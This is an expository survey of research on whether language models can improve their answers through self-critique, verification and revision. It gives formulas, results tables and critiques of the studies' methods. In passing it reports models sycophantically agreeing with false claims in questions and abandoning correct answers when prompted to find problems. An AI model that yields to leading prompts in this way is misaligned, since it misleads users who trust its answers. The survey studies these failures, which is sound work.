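$$P_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x) \geq 1-\delta\big] \geq 1-\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the new model must give the original model's most probable response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. In practice, a probability above 50% on a prompt is enough, because greedy decoding is then certain to find that response.

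The difficulty depends on *coverage*, which is how often the original model already produces the response in question:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

This is the average number of samples needed to get the most probable response. If that response has a probability of 5% on every prompt, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 20. For long responses, it can be extremely large.

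Audrey Huang's team proved a lower limit for methods that only sample responses and read off their probabilities. In the worst case, the number of samples must grow roughly in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$. They also proved that a simple method comes close to this limit. It samples many responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains the model on those. If the set of possible models is rich enough to represent the result, the method needs on the order of

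$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\epsilon^2}$$

samples, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce and $\rho$ is the accepted chance of failure. A version that uses reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on coverage, but only under further assumptions about the models.

The theorems prove that a model can learn, without outside help, to give the response to which it already assigns the highest probability, but not that this response is right. If that response is wrong, sharpening will make the model give it more often.

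To test whether probability is a good guide to correctness, the researchers drew up to 50 responses to each question and chose the most probable. This was more accurate than a single random sample for every model and task they tested. Results were more mixed against greedy decoding, although every model improved on at least one task and every task had at least one model that improved. Drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, either because a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide or because the most probable responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

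Training on the chosen responses raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy on MATH by 19% relative to its original greedy answers, but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures may overstate the gains from the method, because the researchers trained only in cases that had already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly reports that self-refinement mainly helped small reasoning models find solutions they were already capable of reaching. These models often express uncertainty as they reason, but this improves their chances of success less than it does for larger models.

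### Reflection as a search through possible solutions

To choose its most probable response, a model has to compare complete responses. A critique that identifies a faulty step could save much more work, because it would rule out every solution that continues from that step.

Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. All 30 will be right in about 0.12% of attempts, so it takes about 800 independent attempts on average to get one correct solution. With 60 steps, it takes about 650,000. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) shows that good critiques can remove this exponential growth.

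In their theory, the model makes an attempt, and after each failure a reflection marks one step as wrong. Every attempt and every mark stays in the context. If $\ell_0(a\mid h)$ is the model's raw score for taking step $a$ after the partial solution $h$, and reflections have marked that step $n(h,a)$ times, the score becomes

$$\ell(a\mid h) = \ell_0(a\mid h) - \eta\,n(h,a)$$

Each mark makes the step less likely by a factor of $e^{-\eta}$ relative to the alternatives. The model then produces a correct solution, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

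$$\tilde O\left(nW\Big[m_r + \frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\eta\,p_r}\Big] + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{p_r^2}\right)$$

attempts. Here $n$ is the number of steps, $W$ is the largest number of options at any step, and $\gamma$ is the smallest probability that the model gives to a correct next step. Once the same first mistake has spoiled $m_r$ attempts, a reflection identifies it with probability at least $p_r$. The symbol $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With the other quantities fixed, the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

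The theorem holds even if critiques correctly locate the first mistake only 10% of the time ($p_r = 0.1$). But it assumes that every marked step is wrong, even if it isn't the first wrong one. An extension allows a limited number of false marks against each correct step, and the number of attempts grows in proportion to that limit.

The assumption that critiques beat chance belongs to another theorem in the paper, about how strongly a model should react to them. It supposes that a critique marks the first wrong step with probability $p_r$ and otherwise marks the last correct one. The best reaction is then

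$$\eta = \ln\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}$$

If critiques are right 75% of the time, each mark against a step should cut that step's probability relative to the alternatives to a third. If they are right 50% of the time, $\eta$ is zero and the model should ignore the critiques.

Critiques that focus on late steps are also of little use. If reflections mark only steps in the second half of an $n$-step solution until all the wrong ones there are eliminated, the model's choice of first step may not improve for $2^{n/2}$ attempts, which is more than 30,000 for a 30-step problem. Encouraging steps that seem correct is risky too, because encouraging a wrong one lowers the chance of success.

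The theorem's limitation for self-correction is that the search stops as soon as the model produces a correct solution, and the model reflects only after failures. The theorem therefore covers how many attempts the model needs to produce a correct solution, but not whether the model would recognise it. One multiplication is enough to check proposed factors of 8051, but a model solving a word problem could need an oracle signal that its answer is correct to know when to stop.

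The paper's experiments give the theory only modest support. A small Qwen model could sometimes locate the first wrong step in simple arithmetic and equations, but the researchers had planted those errors. They also had small reasoning models continue from successive points in their reasoning on a competition problem, and measured how often the models solved it. The success rate generally rose along solutions that ended correctly and stayed low along those that didn't. This pattern is partly a result of sorting the solutions by how they ended.

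Even in successful solutions, most individual self-corrections changed the chance of success very little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. Many of the unsuccessful attempts went back to steps the model had already rejected, which the theory assumes won't happen.

### When the checker shares the model's mistakes

Both theories depend on a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. Correlated errors can almost erase it. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

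$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{at}{at+(1-a)f}$$

For a model that is right 80% of the time and a checker that accepts 95% of right answers, the value of the check depends on $f$:

| Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 20% |
| 90% | 81% | 67% |
| 95% | 80% | 80% |

Acceptance by the first checker is good evidence that an answer is right. Acceptance by the second raises confidence by less than one percentage point, and two thirds of the answers the second checker rejects are right, so replacing them would usually be a mistake. The mutual information between a checker's verdict and whether the answer is right is about 0.35 bits for the first checker and less than 0.005 bits for the second.

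A model could plausibly accept 90% of its wrong answers. Claude 3 Haiku accepted about that share of its own wrong solutions in Li's experiment, although we don't know how many right ones it would have accepted. A model's acceptance can even be evidence against an answer. In the graph-colouring test by Stechly and colleagues, only 17% of the colourings that GPT-4 accepted were right, compared with 24% of all the colourings.

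Repeating the check helps only if its errors are independent. If the first checker in the table accepted an answer twice and the verdicts were independent, the second acceptance would raise confidence from 95% to about 99%. But suppose a checker accepts every right answer and always accepts the same half of the wrong ones. For every 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones will pass any number of checks, so confidence cannot exceed 89%.

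*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) derives a general limit on how much repeated self-critique can reveal about whether an answer is correct. It assumes that all rounds of critique depend on correctness only through a shared pattern of failures, and are otherwise independent. By the data processing inequality, any number of rounds can then reveal no more about correctness than that shared pattern does. An earlier version of the paper adds that repeated critique may make a model more confident without adding information. How close real models come to this limit depends on how strongly their errors overlap, which the theory doesn't determine.

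### People and models revising the same answers

*Reflection or Re-Generation?*, from July 2026, compares how people and language models revise answers. Five models and a group of non-expert annotators rated 908 film reviews from 1 to 10, answered 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning (MalAlgoQA), and answered 250 questions about the order of events (TISER). They then saw each question again with an earlier answer, and could keep or change that answer.

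The table shows the results before and after revision. For film ratings, the figure is the mean squared error, so lower is better.

| | Film ratings (error) | MalAlgoQA (% right) | TISER (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
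| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |

People improved on all three tasks. The models' film ratings all got worse, and their other results barely changed. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, which were tested only on MalAlgoQA, also lost a little accuracy.

Both people and models changed a peer's answer more often than their own, and the difference was larger for models. People usually improved the answers they revised, whoever had written them. Models' revisions helped mainly when the answer came from a weaker source, probably because the models moved it towards the answer they would have given anyway.

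In the oracle condition, the models were told only whether their MalAlgoQA answer was right. A model guessing at random among the three remaining options would correct a third of its wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%, Claude 37%, GPT-4o 33%, and Llama and Mistral only 17%. So three of the five models did no better than guessing when told an answer was wrong. Yet all five could detect their errors to some extent, since without the oracle they changed wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones.

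The prompt may have caused part of the harm. In it, the researchers attributed the earlier answer to "another annotator", apparently even when the model had written it, and asked the model to agree or disagree. When they instead told models to change a film rating only after finding a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and the harm shrank but didn't disappear.

### Do the experiments show that self-conditioning can't help?

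The researchers go further than these results and claim that, without external information, a model that conditions on its own answer can't reduce its uncertainty about the right one. For mutual information with unlimited computation, this follows from the data processing inequality and needs no experiment. But the inequality doesn't imply that accuracy can't improve, and the human results are evidence against that prediction. The people also received nothing except the question and an earlier answer, and they improved. The difference between people and models must therefore have some cause other than the lack of new information, such as how each reconsiders an answer.

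If the human averages include revisions of other people's answers, some of the gain could come from information the reviser didn't already have. The paper's figures on agreement between annotators combine revisions of their own answers with revisions of other people's, but the paper doesn't state whether the averages do too.

The paper's measure of information can't settle the question either. The paper defines the gain from revision as a conditional mutual information, which can never be negative, but it reports negative gains. It actually calculates the change in $-\log_2 \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of repeated runs that give the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that this restates accuracy and isn't independent evidence.

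One of their own results also goes the other way. To test whether gains came from revising or just from a second try, they compared revision with answering again from scratch, ten times for each model and task. On TISER, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% when it revised and 53.0% when it started again (p = 0.002). They say no model improved significantly, but this gain would remain significant even after a strict correction for the 15 comparisons in the table. It is small, and all ten runs used the same 250 questions, so it may not carry over to new ones.

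Results from other tasks fit the general claim less well. Without outside feedback, Gemini 1.5 Pro became much more accurate on Blocksworld, as did DeepSeek V3.1 on SAT. In both tasks, the question contains everything needed to check an answer step by step, as it does with the factors of 8051. A film review doesn't determine exactly how many stars its author gave, so rereading it gives a model much less to check its answer against.

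## On which tasks does self-critique help?

Models correct themselves best on tasks like SAT, where the question contains everything needed to check an answer. They gain little on factual questions. For style and harmlessness, self-critique often raises scores, but much of the gain may come from telling the model more clearly what to write.

### Logic, hard questions and word games

The broadest comparison of tasks is *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, from researchers at Bar-Ilan University. They chose tasks where reviewing an answer might help in different ways. In SAT, the model can check its answer against every clause. On BBEH and HLE, it can go through its reasoning again. In Wordle, Hangman and a small version of Codenames, it can compare its move with alternatives. The Codenames version has three target words and three decoys, and each target guessed adds a point while each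 decoy guessed subtracts one.

For SAT and the games, the model saw its first answer and kept or replaced it in a single step. For BBEH and HLE, it wrote a critique and then a revision. Each test had between 200 and about 500 questions or games. A dagger in the table marks improvements that the paper reports as statistically significant.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
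|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (% right) | 34.6 → 65.0† | 75.6 → 93.6† | 78.6 → 92.7† | 60.7 → 82.9† | 97.0 → 100† |
| BBEH without options (% right) | 17.0 → 25.7† | 28.8 → 31.9† | 35.3 → 47.0† | 38.2 → 43.4† | 80.9 → 82.3† |
| BBEH multiple-choice (% right) | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8† | 42.0 → 47.8† | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE multiple-choice (% right) | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0† | 16.5 → 23.5† | 34.2 → 35.4 |
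| Wordle (score from 0 to 1) | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37† | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28† | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Hangman (% won) | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7† | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames (score, at most 3) | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29† | 1.89 → 2.07† |

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 comparisons, 19 of them significantly. SAT stands out because every model improved, and review removed 46% to 100% of each model's errors. On multiple-choice BBEH, two models' scores fell slightly and only two rose significantly.

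For questions with right and wrong answers, the researchers used McNemar's test, which compares how many wrong answers were corrected with how many right answers were made wrong. Two of the results they mark as significant, Haiku on BBEH without options and DeepSeek on HLE, are not significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test on the published percentages. The researchers apparently used one-sided tests, which make it easier for an improvement to count as significant. The choice of test doesn't affect the SAT results, where the differences are much larger.

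In Codenames, Haiku replaced its clue in almost every turn and scored lower with self-critique. But frequent changes aren't always harmful, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and scored higher. Gemini Pro replaced only 38% and gained the most.

Across the 23 kinds of task in BBEH, review tended to help more when answers were easier to verify and when the task needed more reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated each kind of task from 1 to 100 on both qualities. The average gain from review had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning intensity, but almost none with the models' initial accuracy. Accuracy rose by 16.2 percentage points on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues. It fell by 4.3 points on movie recommendations, which scored low on both ratings.

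The pattern has exceptions. The judges rated bracket puzzles the easiest to verify, but scores on them rose only 3.1 points. Geometric shapes needed a lot of reasoning, but scores on them fell 2.1 points. For individual models, the correlation between gains and verifiability was significant in three of the five, and the correlation between gains and reasoning intensity was significant in two.

### Was it the review or the extra thinking?

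The BBEH gains could also come from a difference between the prompts. The first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine" or to answer with one letter, while the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. This change would help on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, even if the model never looked at its first answer. The researchers checked that their review prompts added no new information about the task, but permission to reason can help as much as new information.

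Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, could think before answering even when the prompt didn't ask it to, and it gained less than 1.5 points on either part of BBEH. But it also had fewer errors to correct, so its small gain only weakly supports the explanation. On HLE, the first prompt did ask for detailed reasoning, and all five models still improved, by 1 to 7 points. However, four of them started below 17%, so they had few correct answers that self-critique could make wrong.

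The largest omission is a comparison with extra sampling. Review took two or three calls to the model, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test self-consistency or other ways of using those calls. For SAT, we can at least estimate what a second attempt might have achieved. If a model solves a share $a$ of the formulas, two independent attempts and a perfect checker would solve at most

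$$1-(1-a)^2$$

This is an upper limit because the formulas a model fails once are probably harder than average. With review, Haiku reached 93.6% against a limit of 94.1%, and DeepSeek reached 92.7% against a limit of 95.4%. Mistral reached 65.0%, well above its limit of 57.3%. So review worked about as well for Haiku and DeepSeek as a second attempt with a perfect checker could have, and better for Mistral, which may have repaired assignments instead of starting again.

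That is good evidence that models can check SAT answers. It doesn't show that review is the best use of the computation, because checking some 40 clauses in writing may take as many tokens as several new attempts. A short program could also check the clauses perfectly using almost no computation.

The word-game results are harder to interpret. In Wordle and Hangman, the review prompt described the guess as coming from "another player", so the model may not have treated it as its own. Mistral never changed a Wordle guess during review, yet its score fell from 0.018 to 0.003, so the drop must come from variation between runs. Such variation could also explain some of the other small changes in the games.

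### The generation-verification gap

Whether checking helps depends on how much better a model is at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this by having a model score its own answers and keep the ones it rated highly. If $f$ is the model that answers and $g$ the model that checks, the *generation-verification gap* is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

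Here $J(f)$ is the average accuracy of all the answers, $\hat u_g$ is the checker's score for an answer, and $w$ turns scores into weights, for example 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. In self-verification, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If 60% of all a model's answers are right and 66% of those it keeps are right, the gap is 6 points.

The researchers drew 128 answers to each question from base models, which haven't had post-training, in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On arithmetic and competition problems, most medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned about each answer before scoring it. The smallest models generally had none.

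On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, filtering made almost no difference. Qwen2-72B answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering its answers raised this by 0.3 points with one threshold and lowered it by 0.05 points with another. Song and colleagues expected this, because a model that never learned a fact can't use it to check an answer.

The result for Sudoku was more surprising. The puzzles were only four by four, and checking a solution just means looking for repeated digits, yet only the largest models had a substantial gap. Qwen2-72B went from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter version started at 2.1% and gained nothing. A task that a program can check easily can still be too hard for a language model to check, as graph colouring was for GPT-4.

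In tests of different combinations of models, the gap grew as the checker became more capable and shrank as the answering model did. Stronger models made errors that were harder to detect. When the researchers repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models had rejected rare but correct ones.

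The gap measures how well a model selects among its answers, and revision requires more than selection. Its baseline is all 128 answers, not the most common one, so a positive gap doesn't mean self-verification beats self-consistency.

### Do models recognise facts they can't recall?

Language models, like people, can sometimes recognise a fact they can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open-weight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to judge statements of these facts correctly before they could state the facts themselves, though most of the difference disappeared with enough training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

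They found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones. Given two conflicting scores, one of them correct, it would therefore accept only the correct one about 70% of the time, only the false one about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

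Percentages for recall and recognition aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets half of the true-or-false questions right but almost never produces a correct score. The smallest GPT-5.4 model recalled none of the facts and judged only 39% of statements correctly, which is worse than chance. Yet subtracting recall from recognition gives it the largest gap of the three GPT-5.4 models. The paper also defines a measure that corrects for guessing.

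Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song's team found no gap on Natural Questions because the models had already seen the facts it tests often enough for recall to catch up. But the models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation unless they knew some facts very well and others not at all.

A simpler explanation is that the two studies used different kinds of wrong answers. Song's team had models check their own wrong answers, which are the ones a model finds most plausible. Davidson's team mostly supplied altered versions of the correct answer, such as a basketball score changed by a few points. Davidson's team distinguished the two situations but didn't test methods in which a model filters its own answers. Their results are encouraging for a user who already has two candidate answers, but the near-zero gap on Natural Questions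 is more relevant to a model reviewing its own answer to a factual question.

Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium didn't help much either, and recall stayed almost unchanged in both model families. GPT-5.4 accepted 90% of the true statements, up from 82%, but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones. In one response about lottery numbers from 2002, a model wrote that it had no access to a database, then accepted the statement on the assumption that it came from the official record.

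Self-critique can also miss outdated facts. When Davidson's team retrained their models on new answers to the same questions, the models gave the new answers but still accepted the old ones. A model could therefore approve an outdated answer during review, even though it would give the current one if asked directly. Self-critique may work better on long lists of facts, because a model can check each item separately.

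### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct reply to Huang and colleagues' negative results. Liu and colleagues argued that the harm in the earlier tests came from the instruction to "find problems" and a temperature above zero.

In one example, GPT-3.5 answers that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When told to find problems with its answer, it notes that snakes also live in other places and switches to "tropical forest". It keeps "field" when given a neutral request to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate one.

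When a model reviews its own answer, a higher temperature makes it more likely to give the verdict to which it assigns the lower probability. If it assigns 70% to "correct" and 30% to "incorrect", it will answer "incorrect" 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 16% of the time at 0.5, and never at zero. Temperature matters most when a model gives its verdict before its reasons, as GPT-3.5 tended to. With its first answers held fixed, review raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA by 0.1 points at a temperature of zero but lowered it by 2.4 points at 1. GPT-4, which usually gave its reasons first, was much less sensitive to temperature.

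With neutral prompts and zero temperature, average accuracy over six sets of questions rose for all four models in the main test:

| Model | First answer (%) | Told to find problems (%) | Neutral prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 80.5 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 74.8 |

These tests meet some of the requirements for a fair evaluation. They used no oracle signal, and the first prompt already included an instruction to reason. But the neutral prompt helped mainly by reducing the number of correct answers the model spoiled. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 corrected 32 answers and spoiled 149 when told to find problems. With the neutral prompt, it corrected 12 and spoiled 11, a net gain of one question out of 1,221.

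Some larger gains seem to come from poor first answers. At zero temperature, GPT-4 gained 3.5 points on CommonSenseQA, but its first answers scored only 81.0%. At temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, its first answers scored 84.5% to 86.5%, and review changed its accuracy by at most half a point. Qwen2.5-14B gained almost 12 points on average over three tests, but it had started 7 points below the 3-billion-parameter version. The larger model would normally do better, so something probably went wrong with its first answers.

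The paper also didn't compare review, which took three calls per question, with self-consistency. This matters because a single call did as well as review in one of the paper's own experiments. When GPT-3.5 first answered without being asked to reason, a review that put reasons before the verdict raised its score from 75.35% to 75.92%. Asking it to reason in its first answer also gave 75.92%, with no review.

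### Revising only when unsure

A model could also use its confidence to decide which answers to revise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Confidence Matters*. In their example, John has 20 playlists of 300 songs, each song is 10 hours long, and the model correctly answers that they total 60,000 hours. When told to find problems with its answer, the model apologises and denies that the songs are 10 hours long, although this is given in the question. The alternative prompt tells the model to revise its answer only if it is not very confident in it. According to Liu and colleagues, this method improved accuracy for four models.

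Having a model review only the answers it is unsure about makes sense if it is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose it gets 80 questions out of 100 right and is confident in 90% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. It will then review 8 right answers and 10 wrong ones, instead of 80 and 20. If it reviewed every answer, review would help only if it corrected wrong answers at more than 4 times the rate at which it made right answers wrong. If it reviews only the unsure ones, the first rate has to be just over 0.8 times the second among those answers.

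Telling a model to revise only when its confidence is low does nothing for wrong answers it gives with high confidence, and stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Liu and Meng found that asking for stated confidence lowered scores. A fair test would compare the confidence prompt with a neutral prompt and with self-consistency, using the same number of tokens. It should also report how many right and wrong answers the model revised, because a model that always claimed to be confident would never change a right answer to a wrong one but would also correct nothing.

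### Style, tone and harmlessness

A polite email or an unbiased story has no single right version, so it is less clear what counts as a correction. A model may still recognise quality that it can't produce. Davidson and colleagues call this an aesthetic gap and cite evidence that models sometimes prefer stronger models' writing to their own. But such judgements are hard to score objectively, and a model acting as judge can be biased towards its own writing.

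Review can also improve this kind of writing just by making the goal clearer. If a user asks for a letter and then asks the model to make it friendlier, the second request adds information. The model could have written the friendlier letter at once if the user had asked for it. Much of Self-Refine's gain on CommonGen-Hard came from this kind of late instruction.

Research on moral self-correction started with instructing models to avoid harmful output. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested whether models trained on human feedback could do this. They found that the ability appeared at about 22 billion parameters and usually grew with model size and with this training. They attributed this to the models being able to follow instructions and having learned concepts such as stereotyping and discrimination. Neither ability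 requires a model to find a fault in an earlier draft.

In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Guangliang Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined moral self-correction more closely in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and RealToxicity, in which a model continues a text that may invite an offensive reply. The BBQ questions they chose don't give enough information to answer, so the correct response is always "unknown".

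For Mistral-7B, several rounds of instructions such as "please do not rely on bias or stereotypes" raised scores considerably:

| Test | First answer | Goal restated | Goal restated, with written reasoning | Feedback from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (% unbiased) | 58.6 | 87.0 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Disability (% unbiased) | 69.4 | 88.1 | 97.6 | 98.7 |
| Gender identity (% unbiased) | 78.9 | 91.8 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
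| Religion (% unbiased) | 89.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 97.3 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.022 |

The researchers then tested whether the models could recognise what they had improved. For RealToxicity, a model saw two of its responses from different rounds and had to pick the less toxic one. Mistral-7B was less reliable at this than at reducing toxicity. For BBQ, it had to name the group the stereotype was about, and adding the self-correction instructions made it worse at this for four of six kinds of bias. Guangliang Liu and colleagues conclude that moral self-correction isn't innate, meaning it comes from superficial associations with the instructions rather than from sensitivity to moral differences.

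An earlier paper from the same group, *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024), reached a similar view by examining the models' hidden states. Instructions made the output more moral without greatly reducing the signs of immorality in those states. The paper suggests that the instructions provide a context in which a moral answer is the likely continuation. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) examines why the method works despite being superficial. According to Guangliang Liu's team, the instructions reduce the model's uncertainty, and its performance then settles down over repeated rounds.

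The evidence that the models lack moral sensitivity is weaker than the evidence that restating the goal helps. Two responses from neighbouring rounds may be almost equally toxic, so picking the less toxic one may be harder than lowering toxicity over the whole process. All three models were smaller than the smallest in which Ganguli and colleagues saw the ability, so the conclusion may not apply to much larger models.

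The BBQ scores have a different limitation. "Unknown" is always the correct answer, so a model that gave it every time would score 100%. The test therefore can't show whether the instructions also make models refuse to answer when the text clearly identifies the person being asked about. To measure that, researchers would have to include questions that the text gives enough information to answer. They could also put the instruction about stereotypes in the first prompt, so that any further gain would have to come from reviewing the draft.

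## Does checking an answer claim by claim catch hallucinations?

A *hallucinated claim* is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the given source. A long answer can mix several such claims with many true ones, so a single verdict on the whole answer is of little use. *Factored verification* splits the answer into claims and checks each one separately. It catches many hallucinated claims, but it can also remove true ones, and it misses any error that the model repeats during the check.

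### The procedure

Suppose a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the model lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Clinton is the wrong entry, since she was born in Chicago. A factored check has five steps:

1. Split the draft into claims, such as "Hillary Clinton was born in New York City".
2. Turn each claim into a question that doesn't give away the answer, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
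3. Answer each question in a new prompt, without the draft. The model answers Chicago, Queens and the Bronx.
4. Compare the answers with the draft. Queens and the Bronx are in New York City, but Chicago isn't.
5. Revise the draft by removing Clinton.

The model had already learned where Clinton was born. But she was a senator for New York, so her name is a likely continuation of a list of New York politicians.

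The example is adapted from *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), in which ChatGPT also listed Michael Bloomberg, who was born in Boston.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested three ways of answering the questions. In the *joint* version, the model writes and answers the questions in one prompt that includes the draft. In the *two-step* version, it writes the questions in one prompt, then answers them all in a second prompt that omits the draft. In the *factored* version, it answers each question in a separate prompt.

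The experiments used Llama 65B, a model not trained as an assistant, with worked examples in its prompts. One test had 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with correct answers taken from the public database Wikidata. Another had 55 harder requests, such as naming orchids found only in Vietnam. Precision is the share of listed entries that are right. The numbers of names below are the paper's averages per question multiplied by 56.

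| Method | Right names, Wikidata | Wrong names, Wikidata | Precision, Wikidata (%) | Precision, harder lists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 33 | 165 | 17 | 12 |
| Joint | 23 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Two-step | 21 | 38 | 36 | 21 |
| Factored | 21 | 44 | 32 | 22 |

The two-step check removed 77% of the wrong names, but also 36% of the right ones. The paper calls the loss of right names relatively small, but only 21 remained across the 56 lists, so at least 35 lists ended up with none.

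The individual questions were much easier for the model than producing a correct list, but it still got about 30% of them wrong. This explains both results. If the model gives the wrong birthplace for someone who belongs on the list, it will probably remove that person. A wrong name survives mainly when the model repeats its original mistake about the birthplace. Checking with open questions is therefore better at removing wrong names than at keeping right ones.

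The two-step and factored versions differ by only a few names, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the paper's counts for the harder lists don't match its precision figures. It gives averages of 0.50 right and 0.52 wrong entries after the two-step check, which would mean a precision of 49%, not the reported 21%.

Results were better on other tasks. On 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when, factored checking raised precision from 40% to 50%. It also raised the share of correct answers the model found from 38% to 46%, so it did more than delete entries.

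For biographies, the researchers used FActScore, an automatic measure that splits a text into small facts and looks for evidence for each one. They also added a separate prompt that compared each fact with the result of the check. The share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 63.7% with the factored version alone, and to 71.4% with the extra step. With that step, the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell by only about 0.5.

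Shorter biographies alone probably don't explain the gain. When the researchers cut biographies written by another model, Llama 2 70B, to ten sentences, its score rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%. But they didn't test whether it would work better to use the same computation to write several drafts and keep the claims that recur.

### Why the draft should stay hidden

A model tends to repeat a claim if it can see that claim while checking it. The joint version, in which the draft stays visible, did worse than the factored version on all four tasks.

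A model can also agree with a false claim when the question states it. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked ChatGPT when Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, was born, and it correctly answered 29 July 1957. When they asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it said yes. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then named the hospital in Washington where he was born. On the harder lists, the factored version had a precision of 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions.

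### Checking a summary against its sources

Chain-of-Verification checks claims against the model's memory. A model that has summarised a document can instead check each claim in its summary against the document. If the document was part of the original task, this is still intrinsic self-correction, because the model gets no new information. If the system looks up a document only for the check, the feedback is external. Success in either case shows that a model can compare a sentence with a text, but not that it can tell when its memory is wrong.

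George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, studied this easier case at Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the sources didn't support it, even if it was true. Their method gives each claim a probability of being supported and multiplies these to get a probability for the whole summary:

$$P_{\text{summary}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{\text{claim}_i}$$

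A low result suggests a hallucination. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and it tends to give longer summaries lower scores. For example, a summary with ten claims scores only about 60%, even if each claim has a probability of 95%.

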